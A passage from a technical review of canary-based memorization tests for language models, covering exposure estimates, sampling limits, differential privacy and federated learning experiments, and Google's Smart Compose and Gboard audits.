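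Two canaries at the ceiling get the same exposure even if the model has memorized one far more strongly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues compared two ways of placing canaries in training, median exposure was 13.29, the maximum, in both cases, and they note that the ceiling limits what the comparison can reveal. A tester who samples the comparison set can raise the ceiling by drawing more sequences, but their set already contained every four-digit code, so enlarging it would have required longer codes.

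The ceiling also lowers the mean exposure. Suppose 40% of the canaries have an exposure of 12 and the rest have 6. With a comparison set of 256 sequences, the highest measurable exposure is 8, so each 12 is recorded as 8. The mean falls from 8.4 to 6.8, while the median stays at 6.

### Sampling error away from rank 1

Far from rank 1, the estimate is precise. If a canary ranks 1,600 among two million, about 1,600 sampled sequences score at least as well as it does. Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different count. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, which here is 40, or 2.5%. The canary's exposure is 10.29, and a 2.5% error in the rank share moves it by only 0.04 points. In general, when the rank share is small:

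standard error of exposure ≈ 1.44 ÷ √rank

The error is about 0.14 points at rank 100 and almost half a point at rank 10. If ten of the two million sequences rank at or above the canary, a 95% confidence interval for its exposure runs from 16.7 to 18.7. *The Secret Sharer* describes sampling as inefficient when few sequences outrank the canary, because only a very large sample will contain enough of them.

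Sampling error is usually small compared with the differences between canaries. If a model has not learned the canaries, their exposures still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.44 points. With only 256 comparison sequences, the sampling error for a canary near the middle of the list is about 0.09 points. A tester who wants a more precise average at low exposures will therefore gain more from planting more canaries than from drawing more sequences.

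### What first place in a sample shows

When no sampled sequence beats the canary, the tester can only put a limit on the share of sequences that would. Let q be the proportion of all possible sequences that score at least as well as the canary. The chance that n independent draws miss all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

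For two million draws, the bound is about 1.5 in a million. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored three-word suffixes, of which there are 10¹², so a canary that ranks first in their sample could still have 1.5 million suffixes ahead of it in the whole space. Thakkar and colleagues scored four-word suffixes, of which there are 10¹⁶, so a canary with the same result could have 15 billion ahead of it. In either case the canary might also be first in the whole space, and the sample cannot show whether it is.

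Ranking first among two million supports, with 95% confidence, an exposure of at least 19.3, which is 1.6 points below the ceiling. The true value could be as large as 39.9 for three words or 53.2 for four. The formula's figure of 20.9 is also a lower bound, but with only 63% confidence.

With a smaller sample, a canary can rank first even when many more unsampled suffixes have lower perplexity. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization in Language Models via Alternating Teaching*, Liu, Zhang and Peng (2022) planted 100 five-word canaries and counted one as memorized if its last three words had lower perplexity than 1,000 random suffixes. Their vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows about a trillion three-word suffixes, so a canary could rank first even if three billion of them had lower perplexity.

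One of their models ranked all 100 canaries first in this test, but a beam search that kept the 100 most likely continuations found none of them. The search was harder because it started from one word of the canary, while the ranking started from two. But the results would be compatible even without that difference. If each canary had its own sample, the model rated the canary more likely in all 100,000 comparisons, which limits the average share of suffixes more likely than the canary's to about 3 in 100,000. That still allows an average of 30 million such suffixes per canary, far more than the 100 continuations the search kept.

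The table applies the bound to a canary that ranks first in each of five tests.

| Test | Sequences sampled | Exposure ceiling | Share that could still match or beat the canary | Number in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | 256 | 8.0 | 1.2% | 120 million of 10¹⁰ |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.3% | 3 billion of 10¹² |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, screenshot tasks | 19,999 | 14.3 | 0.015% | 1.3 billion of 2⁴³ |
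| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 2 million | 20.9 | 0.00015% | 1.5 million of 10¹² |
| Thakkar and colleagues | 2 million | 20.9 | 0.00015% | 15 billion of 10¹⁶ |

The canary's own score provides another limit, and this one needs no sample. The probabilities of all suffixes of a given length add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/P of them can have a probability of P or more. It follows that:

rank in the full space ≤ 2^(log-perplexity)

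A four-word suffix with a log-perplexity of 25 bits cannot rank worse than 33.5 million, whereas the sample of two million allows a rank as high as 15 billion. In the nine-digit example, the canary's log-perplexity of 14.63 bits means that at most 25,000 of the billion numbers could have scored as well or better, and the full count showed that none did. Readers can apply this limit to any test that reports log-perplexities along with ranks.

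### Why false positives need far fewer sequences

Ranking first against two million sampled sequences is extremely strong evidence that the canary influenced the model. The canary and the sampled sequences were drawn at random in the same way, so Lemma 1 applies within the sample. The false positive rate is therefore 1 in 2,000,001, even if millions of sequences outside the sample would have outranked the canary.

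A test at the 1% level needs only 99 alternatives, and one at the 0.1% level needs 999. With the 1,000 suffixes that Liu and colleagues used, a model that had learned none of the 100 canaries would produce about 0.1 false positives on average. A tester with 1,000 canaries who wants less than a 1% chance of any false positive needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for each canary, and two million sequences are also more than enough for that.

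A larger set helps to detect weak effects. For example, suppose one sequence in 200 would match or beat a canary. Against 99 alternatives, the canary must rank first to pass at the 1% level, which happens 61% of the time. Against 9,999 alternatives, any rank up to 100 passes. The canary would have about 50 sequences ahead of it, so it would almost always pass. Beyond this size, more sequences add little to a test at the 1% level.

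### Extending the sample with a fitted curve

*The Secret Sharer* describes a way to estimate exposures above the sampling ceiling. The tester scores a random sample and fits a skew-normal curve to the log-perplexities. The area under the curve at or below the canary's score estimates the share of sequences that score at least as well as the canary, and the estimated exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that area. The tester can calculate this even if every sampled sequence scores worse than the canary.

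Many of the largest exposures in that work depend on such a curve. In one experiment, the planted sequence was eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, which gives a maximum exposure of 144. In another, with a character-level model, exposure reached 60 after 16 insertions. To measure an exposure of 60 by sampling, a tester would have to score about 10¹⁸ sequences.

The estimate can also exceed the true maximum. A space of a billion numbers has a maximum exposure of 29.9, but Carlini and colleagues report fitted values between 35 and 38 for four recurrent networks (models that read text one token at a time) trained with a nine-digit canary. This happens because the fitted curve is smooth and has some area below every score. At an exposure of 38, it predicts only 0.004 sequences out of a billion at or below the canary's score, although the true count is at least one because it includes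 the canary. The excess is still useful because it grows as the canary's score falls further below the rest of the distribution.

The curve is reliable only to the extent that it fits the extreme tail. The billion scores in the nine-digit experiment closely followed such a curve, but Carlini and colleagues formally checked the fit on only a million of them. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative proportions. With a million scores, the test does not detect gaps smaller than about one part in a thousand. An exposure of 30 corresponds to one part in a billion, so the curve could pass this test and still be badly wrong in the extreme tail.

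In a more direct check, they trained models on a canary from a space of about 2³⁰ numbers and then searched each model for it. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Since the true maximum was about 30, the fitted values seem to have been accurate to within a few points in that setting.

Small errors in the fit distort the exposure estimate more the further the canary lies from the mean. Suppose the log-perplexities follow a normal curve and the canary lies six standard deviations below the mean, giving it an exposure of 29.9. Underestimating the standard deviation by 5% raises the estimate to 32.8, and overestimating it by 5% lowers the estimate to 27.4. For a true exposure of 10, the same errors give estimates of 10.8 and 9.3. For a true exposure of 144, nearly 14 standard deviations out, underestimating the standard deviation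 by 5% adds 15 points.

A larger sample reduces this error. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 4% with 256 scores from a normal distribution, and by 0.05% with two million. A skew-normal fit also has to estimate the skew, which adds to the error. If the real tail has a different shape from the fitted curve, a larger sample won't correct the mismatch.

### Two recent choices: 256 strings and 20,000 codes

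Marek and colleagues used a very small comparison set in their benchmark of privacy in fine-tuned models. Their canary is a string of ten tokens placed in front of an ordinary text, and they added such strings to 1% of the fine-tuning data. To measure exposure, they put 256 fresh strings of the same type in front of the same text and compared the model's losses. They drew the ten tokens with replacement from a pool of ten, so the set covers a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰ possible strings.

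They tried both sampling and curve fitting on these sets, found that the two performed similarly, and kept sampling because it took less computation. Their evidence for the similarity is a strong linear correlation between the two estimates, with an extremely small p-value. This supports using either method to order canaries by exposure in the range that sampling covers, but strongly correlated estimates can still differ by several points. The comparison also can't validate the fitted curve at exposures above 8, where the sampled estimate stops and a tester would most want a substitute.

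Several of their results are at that limit. Without differential privacy, the exposure was 8.00 on two book datasets when they used prefix tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. It was also 8.00 on three datasets when they retrained all the parameters and used invisible characters as canaries. Readers cannot tell from these values which method leaks more.

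A comparison set of 256 strings was mostly large enough for the private models. At an epsilon of 8, exposures averaged over datasets were between about 1.2 and 2.1 for every method and canary type, close to the chance mean of 1.42 for a set of this size. The benchmark also describes exposures at an epsilon of 0.1 as close to chance, but its detailed results include an exception. When the team retrained all parameters on data resembling the model's original training text, random-token canaries had an average exposure of 3.74 at an epsilon of 0.1, compared with 1.56 at an epsilon of 8. Sampling error in the comparison sets is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so drawing more strings would probably not remove it.

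Schwarzschild and colleagues could score every four-digit code, but their experiments with models that read screenshots used longer codes, such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. Each has one of eight three-letter tags followed by eight characters from an alphabet of 32, which gives 2⁴³, or 8.8 trillion, possible codes. They ranked the true code against a fixed bank of 19,999 random decoys, so the highest possible result was 14.29. They state that a code ranked first is first only within this bank, not among all possible codes.

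They ranked any decoy that scored exactly the same as the true code ahead of it, so each tie worsened the code's rank. To reduce ties, they computed the scores with 32-bit numbers rather than the coarser 16-bit format they used to generate text.

A code can rank first in the bank even if the model has learned only part of it. Suppose a model has learned the tag and the first three characters but nothing about the last five. A random decoy has a 1 in 262,144 chance of sharing that opening, so there is a 93% chance that none of the 19,999 decoys does. In that case, the true code will rank first if the model favours codes with the learned opening over all others. But 33.5 million codes in the full space share the opening, and the true code is equally likely to hold any place among them. Partial learning of this kind may be one reason why some codes rank first in the bank although the model does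 not reproduce them.

In this example, the true exposure is at least 18, so a reported 14.29 understates it. A fitted curve could instead overstate it by a wide margin, because the decoys would probably include none of the 33.5 million rivals and the curve would describe only the other codes. The near misses in the nine-digit experiment form a small cluster of the same kind.

### Choosing a size

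The right size depends on the question. To find out whether training on a canary had any effect, a few hundred to a few thousand sequences are enough, and extra computing is better spent on more canaries. To compare exposures between models or doses, the tester needs a set large enough to keep most canaries below the ceiling. A useful target is about 100 sequences ahead of the canary, which keeps the standard error near 0.14 points. For an exposure of e, this takes about 100 × 2ᵉ sequences:

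| Exposure to measure | Sequences needed for a standard error of about 0.14 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 102,000 |
| 14 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 105 million |

Sampling is poorly suited to showing that a canary ranks first in the whole space. If exactly one sequence outranks the canary, a tester who samples without repetition must score 95% of the space to have a 95% chance of finding that sequence.

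The early models needed only modest computation to score a sequence. *The Secret Sharer* estimates that scoring all sixteen-digit numbers would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor, which works out at about 77,000 numbers a second. At that rate, two million sequences take less than half a minute and 10¹² take about five months. The tester has to repeat the scoring for every canary, because each has its own prefix.

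If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a billion parameters would need about 12 hours to score two million sequences for one canary on the same hardware, but less than six seconds to score 256. These figures are rough, since large models tend to use the hardware more efficiently, but the difference shows why a benchmark with many models and training methods might use a small comparison set.

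Full counts can take less computation than one might expect from these figures, because one evaluation of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Scoring all 10,000 four-digit codes takes only 1,111 evaluations, one for each possible opening of zero to three digits. Scoring all 10¹² three-word suffixes from a 10,000-word vocabulary takes about 100 million evaluations, which should be feasible for a model as small as the Google teams' keyboard models. That count would give an exact rank in place of the bound of 1.5 million.

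Scoring every four-word suffix would take 10¹² evaluations, but a tester can skip most of them if the canary's log-perplexity is low. Adding a word never lowers the log-perplexity, so the tester can drop any opening with a higher log-perplexity than the whole canary, and all its continuations. If the canary's log-perplexity is 25 bits, at most 33.5 million openings of each length remain. The tester can then count every suffix that outranks the canary without scoring the other 10¹⁶ or so.

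If the question is how often the model would produce the canary, no comparison set is necessary. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, calculate the chance of generating a given suffix from a single query and convert it into a number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the number needed to succeed at least once with probability p is:

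attempts ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − s)

When a model samples words according to its unaltered probabilities, a suffix with a log-perplexity of 20 bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, so a tester would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. The tester still needs a comparison set to attribute that probability to training on the canary.

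## Experiments with planted phrases in simulated training

A tester who controls both the data and the training run can train a model several times with the same canaries, changing one part of the training method each time. A change in the canaries' ranks then shows how the new method affects memorization, apart from chance variation between runs. Researchers used this design from 2018 to 2022 on models that were tiny by current standards. The exact figures don't carry over to current models, but the comparisons between training methods are still informative.

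### Exposure during training

Carlini and colleagues followed a canary through training, using the small character-level model from the nine-digit example. They put the canary near the start of the text, turned off shuffling so it came up at the same point in every pass, and estimated its exposure after each batch. When they trained the model on a tenth of the data, exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. An exposure of 3 is weak evidence by itself, since one in eight unlearned canaries would reach it by chance. But exposure also jumped each time the model trained on the batch containing the canary, which would not happen by chance, and then drifted mostly downwards until the next pass.

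The next experiment used only 5% of the text, so little that the model soon began to overfit. Its loss on test text fell until the tenth pass and then rose. Exposure peaked at the tenth pass and was significantly lower by the fortieth. A developer who stopped training when test loss was lowest, a common guard against overfitting, would have stopped when exposure was highest. The canary ranked first at every pass after the tenth, so its rank alone would not have shown the later decline. The exposure estimate showed it because it came from a fitted curve.

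Other standard remedies for overfitting did not help either. Penalizing large parameters (weight decay) and randomly disabling parts of the network during training (dropout) had no detectable effect on exposure. The canary still ranked first after Carlini and colleagues rounded every parameter to one of 256 values. Larger training batches increased memorization, even though the models reached nearly the same loss.

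Only differentially private training removed the effect. It limits, or clips, how much any single training example can change the model, then adds random noise to the combined change. The table shows the results for models trained on text with one canary. The RMSProp optimizer adapts the step size for each parameter, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the simpler standard method.

| Optimizer | Epsilon | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
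|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | no privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| RMSProp | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp | 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| SGD | no privacy | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| SGD | infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 |

Nearly all the measured protection was already present at the loosest setting, an epsilon of a billion, where test loss was 8% higher than the non-private model's. Tightening epsilon to 0.65 raised that gap to 44%, while exposure stayed in the range that chance can produce. One canary near the chance level is not enough to determine what the stricter guarantee added. Training with an epsilon of a billion adds almost no noise, so most of the protection at that setting probably came from gradient clipping.

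Exposures can be compared fairly only between models of similar quality, because a model that learns little in general may also memorize little. The non-private SGD model had an exposure far below 31, but it also predicted text worse than every private RMSProp model.

### Ninety canaries in simulated federated learning

Thakkar and colleagues had noticed that keyboard models trained by federated learning memorized rare phrases less than centrally trained ones. To find out why, they separately varied three things that differ between the two methods: how the text is grouped, how the model learns from it and how much text goes into each update.

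Their data came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They divided it into about 392,000 simulated users with about 2,000 words each, which gave 93 million short records, or roughly 240 per user. The model was the 1.3-million-parameter word model described earlier.

The researchers planted 90 canaries, ten in each of nine configurations. For each canary, they picked users at random and replaced about 1%, 10% or 100% of each selected user's records with the canary. The table gives the expected number of copies, calculated from the size of the dataset.

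| Share of each carrier's records replaced | About 8 carriers | About 24 carriers | About 78 carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 56 | 186 |
| 10% | 186 | 558 | 1,860 |
| 100% | 1,860 | 5,580 | 18,600 |

A canary counted as memorized if it ranked first against two million random suffixes, though it might not rank first among all possible suffixes. Ordinary training updated the model after each batch of 32 to 256 records. Federated averaging used 500 to 5,000 users per round, with several training steps on each user's text. For the shuffled data, the team mixed all the records and assigned them to artificial users. The ranges below cover four batch sizes for each method.

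| Training method | Data | Ranked first, of 90 | Found by beam search, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | shuffled | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Ordinary | grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging | shuffled | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Federated averaging | grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 |

All these models predicted the next word about equally well, with accuracies between 23.7% and 24.6%, so weaker learning does not explain the differences.

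Federated averaging reduced the number of canaries that ranked first only when the data was grouped by user, as it is on real phones. On shuffled data, it increased the number. Grouping cut the count from 65 to 26 under federated averaging with 5,000 users per round, but only from 53 to 51 under ordinary training in batches of 256 records, which makes about the same number of passes over the data.

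Thakkar and colleagues suspect that the clustering of the canaries themselves is crucial. If eight users hold all 186 copies of a canary and each round includes 5,000 users, at least one of the eight takes part in about one round in ten. Shuffling the copies across about 186 artificial users raises this to about nine rounds in ten. The canary then affects most updates, and the model has less time to lose it in between.

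The number of carriers also mattered when the total number of copies was the same. In federated training on grouped data, none of the ten canaries with about 186 copies spread among eight carriers ranked first, but at least one with the same number of copies spread among 78 carriers did. No canary with about 19 copies, the fewest tested, ranked first under any method, even after about 100 passes. Carlini and colleagues' model had memorized a canary planted only once, but its training text was only 5 megabytes.

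### Clipping, noise and the length of training

Thakkar and colleagues added differential privacy by clipping each user's contribution to a round and adding noise to the combined update. They also tried clipping without noise, which gives no formal privacy guarantee. The table compares these versions at 5,000 users per round. Lower test perplexity is better.

| Data | Passes | Method | Ranked first | Found by beam search | Test perplexity |
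|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 100 | plain | 65 | 58 | 57.3 |
| Shuffled | 100 | clipping | 58 | 49 | 60.0 |
| Shuffled | 100 | clipping and noise | 48 | 42 | 63.0 |
| Shuffled | 10 | plain | 28 | 18 | 62.5 |
| Shuffled | 10 | clipping | 28 | 18 | 83.2 |
| Shuffled | 10 | clipping and noise | 26 | 18 | 84.2 |
| Grouped | 100 | plain | 26 | 2 | 58.2 |
| Grouped | 100 | clipping | 11 | 0 | 61.5 |
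| Grouped | 100 | clipping and noise | 12 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Grouped | 10 | plain | 0 | 0 | 67.9 |
| Grouped | 10 | clipping | 0 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Grouped | 10 | clipping and noise | 0 | 0 | 97.1 |

After 100 passes on grouped data, clipping alone reduced the count from 26 to 11, and clipping with noise reduced it to 12. The noise made no measurable difference there, although it caused most of the loss in quality. On shuffled data, it reduced the count from 58 to 48. The noise also provides the formal guarantee, an epsilon of 18.8 after 100 passes. That guarantee limits the influence of a single user, but at least four users carried each canary, so it did not rule out memorization of these canaries.

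Shorter training had a larger effect than either measure. After ten passes on grouped data, the plain model had no canaries in first place, and its perplexity was about the same as that of the private model that had 12. With 2,000 users per round, ten passes again left none in first place, and the perplexity of 61.9 matched that of the ordinary models trained on shuffled data, which had 52 to 54 canaries in first place. A developer who cared only about these counts and model quality would have chosen shorter training over adding noise.

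Counting first places out of all 90 canaries also makes the private model look safer than it was. After 100 passes with clipping and noise, the least heavily planted canary to rank first had 1,860 copies spread among 78 carriers. All 12 canaries that ranked first were therefore among the 30 most heavily planted, a rate of 40% in that group.

Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) later published the study at a workshop as *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*. They describe the private model as resilient to phrases planted thousands of times across more than a hundred users. That description fits the result from beam search, which found none of the phrases, but not the result from the rank test, where 12 phrases ranked first.

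The published version reports the same counts as the 2020 version but describes the tests differently. Random sampling now starts from two words of the canary instead of one, and the beam search succeeds if the canary is among the top five continuations, not only if it is the most likely one. Such changes would normally alter at least a few counts, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. If the later one is right, the scored suffixes have three words, and at most about 1.5 million suffixes, not 15 billion, could still rank ahead of a top-ranked canary.

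### What a count of first places leaves out

When only rank 1 counts, a canary that ranks second among two million is scored the same as one that ranks last, so the zeros after ten passes don't show that the models retained nothing. If a model had learned none of the 90 canaries, about 45 would rank in the better half of their comparison sets, and the chance of 57 or more doing so would be below 1%. Counting the canaries in the better half could reveal a weak effect that counting only first places would miss.

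The rule can also exaggerate a difference. If one training method left every canary at rank 1 and another left every canary at rank 3, the counts would be 90 and 0, although the exposures would be 20.9 and 19.3.

Zhang, Mironov and Hejazinia (2021), in *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy*, used all the ranks instead. They planted 1,000 three-word canaries in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text, and ranked each against 10,000 random phrases. Their model had 100,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The ranks of unlearned canaries should be uniform, so they used a chi-squared test to measure how far the observed ranks departed from an even spread. (They number ranks in the opposite direction, so a large number in their paper means that the model favours the phrase.)

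| Copies of each canary | No privacy | Standard private training | Their private method | Phrases never planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 9 | 3.24 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 3.27 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

The figures are distances from a uniform distribution. All three results without privacy protection were statistically significant, so three copies were enough to reveal memorization. The paper's own private method, which adds noise only to the parameters it selects for updating, passed the test at three and nine copies but failed at 15. With 1,000 canaries, the test could detect a departure from uniform about a hundredth the size of the smallest one measured without privacy protection.

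The distances and p-values match a test that sorts the ranks into ten equal bins. If that was the test, a distance of 3.27 means that at most about 64% of the canaries were in the most favoured tenth. More than a third therefore ranked outside roughly the top 1,000 of 10,000. A count of first places would have left out these canaries and many others.

Using many canaries also makes it less likely that a canary will outrank the random phrases merely because training made its words more common. About 95% of the vocabulary should occur in at least one canary, so almost all the words in the random phrases were planted too.

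The pattern stopped being uniform somewhere between nine and 15 copies, which led the three researchers to suggest that their method's true epsilon was between 0.07 and 0.11, far below the formal value of 30. This is a conjecture, since a failure to detect memorization does not set an upper limit on epsilon.

Liu and colleagues counted how often planted phrases ranked first, but against only 1,000 random suffixes. Ranking first is much easier against 1,000 than against the two million that Thakkar and colleagues used, so Liu's percentages aren't directly comparable with Thakkar's counts.

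The experiments tested a method called alternating teaching, which trains several teacher models on different users' text, then trains a student model to imitate their predictions, using a different teacher for each successive word. Each canary belonged to one user, so only one teacher had trained on it, and switching teachers weakened the links between its words.

An experiment on a corpus of 40 million sentences compared ordinary training with training from five teacher models that took fixed turns. With the teachers, the share of canaries ranked first fell from 100% to 24% among those with 50 or 100 copies, and from 38% to zero among those with five or ten. Test perplexity rose from 46.9 to 51.0. Adding noise to the teachers' predictions left no canaries ranked first but raised perplexity to 59.2.

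Another of their experiments showed that a model can acquire a canary without training on any text that contains it. They trained a student on Wikipedia articles alone, using the predictions of a single teacher that had trained on the canaries. The student ranked all 100 canaries first. Keeping a secret out of a model's training text is therefore not enough to protect it if the model learns from another that has memorized it.

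### Pretrained models and real text

Most of these experiments trained small models from scratch, often with many passes over the same data. Developers now commonly fine-tune a large pretrained model on their own text. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, found that this reduces the loss in performance from differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn tables of facts into sentences, and scored the results by their overlap with reference texts on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning all the parameters gave a score of 69.5 without differential privacy, 63.2 at an epsilon of 8 and 61.5 at an epsilon of 3. Larger pretrained models performed better under differential privacy, although many researchers had expected the noise to harm them more.

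Those scores measure quality, not memorization. Marek and colleagues measured near-chance average exposure in fine-tuned models at an epsilon of 8, which agrees with what Carlini and colleagues found in their small private models.

None of the experiments with random phrases estimates the risk to real text. The testers chose the doses, and a different mix would have given a different total from the same model, so 26 first places out of 90 does not mean that a user's secret has a 29% chance of being memorized. People's secrets also tend to contain more ordinary language than five random words, and most have fewer carriers.

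Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, also compared federated and central training, but under more realistic conditions, with models of at least a billion parameters and real medical records planted in the fine-tuning data. They gave each model the opening of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Real records have no known randomness space from which to draw a comparison set, so the researchers used the models before fine-tuning as a control, and these reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the passages.

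Federated training usually led to less copying than central training, as in the earlier simulation, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model copied slightly more under federated training. Bossy and colleagues still found "alarmingly high rates of memorization" when they fine-tuned all the parameters. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, reduced copying by up to a factor of ten. Their simulation had three participants, compared with hundreds or thousands of users per round in the Stack Overflow experiments, so averaging diluted each participant's text much less.

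## Tests inside the training of deployed products

Google has published two tests in which it planted canaries in a real product's training data, one for Smart Compose in Gmail and one for the Gboard phone keyboard. Both models learned from private text that the developers could not search for secrets. In *Smart Compose*, Google's announcement of the Gmail feature, Wu (2018) says that the researchers had no access to the emails.

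### Smart Compose

*The Secret Sharer* describes the Smart Compose model as a recurrent network with millions of parameters, trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini's team planted canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Exposure rose with the number of times a canary was planted, but reached only 10 for a canary planted 10,000 times, or once in every 100,000 sequences.

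The team attributes these low values to the amount of data. It trained its smaller models on the same text many times, but trained this one on each canary far less often. An exposure of 10 is still clear evidence that a canary influenced the model, because an unlearned canary would rarely reach it by chance.

How close the canary came to recovery depends on its format. The seven-word canaries had two known words at each end and three random words in the middle, while the five-word canaries had only one random word. If the vocabulary held 50,000 words, a canary with an exposure of 10 would rank about 50th among the possible candidates in the short format and about 120 billionth in the long one. The team concluded that their extraction algorithm was nowhere near able to recover the canary, and this conclusion fits the long format better.

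Google's public claim was broader. Wu wrote that extensive testing had made sure the model memorized "only common phrases used by multiple users", and *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), the product's technical paper, repeats the sentence almost word for word. The published result shows that a random phrase must appear many times before its exposure becomes noticeable. But it counts insertions without dividing them among users, so it cannot distinguish a phrase that one person repeats from a phrase that many people share.

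The product also blends the shared model with a small model for each user, trained on that user's sent mail. The canary test covered the shared model, which could reveal one user's words to another.

### Twenty-seven canaries in a keyboard model

The Gboard experiment varied the number of users and the number of copies separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a next-word model on phones, using Spanish text, in 2,000 rounds over about three weeks. In each round, 20,000 devices sent updates. The system clipped each update to a maximum length of 0.8, averaged the clipped updates and added random noise. In live use, the model's top suggestion was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the keyboard's existing model.

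The team planted the canaries on synthetic devices, which took part in training alongside the real phones. Each device held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of a single canary and the rest came from a public corpus. Each canary appeared on 1, 4 or 16 devices. The team used three canaries for each of the nine combinations of copy count and device count, for a total of 27 canaries on 189 devices.

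The table gives the published results. The ranks are approximate positions among two million random three-word suffixes. The last column shows how many of the three canaries a beam search found when given their first two words.

| Devices sharing the canary | Copies on each device | Expected times seen in training | Ranks of the three canaries | Found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1,550,000; 1,600,000 | 0 |
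| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1,370,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |

The model trained on each canary many more times than there were copies of it, because each synthetic device took part in about 1,150 rounds. For example, a canary with 14 copies on each of four devices had 56 copies in total, but the model trained on it about 64,400 times.

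Ramaswamy and colleagues describe all the canaries that were on a single device, or had only one copy per device, as far from memorized. They call canaries with multiple copies on each of four devices nearly memorized, and those with multiple copies on each of 16 devices fully memorized. Overall, they conclude that the training method leads to very little unintended memorization.

The number of devices holding a canary strongly affected its rank when the canary appeared many times in training. One group of canaries appeared about 230,000 times from a single device, and another appeared about 257,600 times from 16 devices. The first group's best rank was 270,000, while the second group's canaries all ranked first. Clipping is a likely reason, since it caps the length of a device's update however many copies the device holds, and 16 devices can send 16 updates. At lower counts, canaries that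 appeared 16,100 times from one device and those that appeared 18,400 times from 16 devices had broadly similar ranks.

### The ranks as evidence of influence

"Far from memorized" is a fair description if the question is whether somebody could extract the phrase. The best rank among the canaries on one device was 1,600 out of two million. At that proportion, about 800 million of the 10¹² possible three-word suffixes would rank at or above the canary. Beam search found none of these canaries.

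Whether the canaries influenced the model at all is a separate question. If they did not, each rank share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as the lemma on false positives implies. Fisher's method combines several such shares into one probability. It multiplies them and asks how often chance alone would give a product at least as small. For three independent shares with product P, the answer is:

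chance = P × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln P

For one device with 14 copies, the shares are 0.0008, 0.0205 and 0.271. Their product is 0.0000044, so L is 12.3 and the probability is about 0.0004. The next table shows the same calculation for the five groups that the team called far from memorized. The shares and probabilities were calculated from the published ranks and do not appear in the original paper.

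| Devices | Copies on each | Rank shares | Combined chance if the canaries had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.0008, 0.02, 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.0019, 0.056, 0.065 | 0.0006 |

Two of the five groups differ clearly from chance. Testing five groups makes an unlikely result more likely to turn up in at least one, but even after multiplying by five to correct for this, the probabilities are only about 0.002 and 0.003. A single test of all 15 canaries avoids picking out groups and gives a probability of about 0.00006. For the nine canaries on a single device, the probability is about 0.005.

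For 16 devices with one copy each, all three canaries ranked in the top 6.5%, which would happen by chance about once in 3,700 times, so the result doesn't depend on a single canary. The result for 14 copies on one device depends more on its best canary. Without it, the other two give a combined chance of 0.03, though leaving out the best result makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

The remaining three groups show no clear departure from chance, either separately or together. Their nine canaries have a combined probability of 0.29. The model may still have retained something from them, because each group has only three canaries, which can reveal only a fairly strong effect. If all three had the same rank share, each would need to be in about the top 12% for the group's combined result to reach the 5% level.

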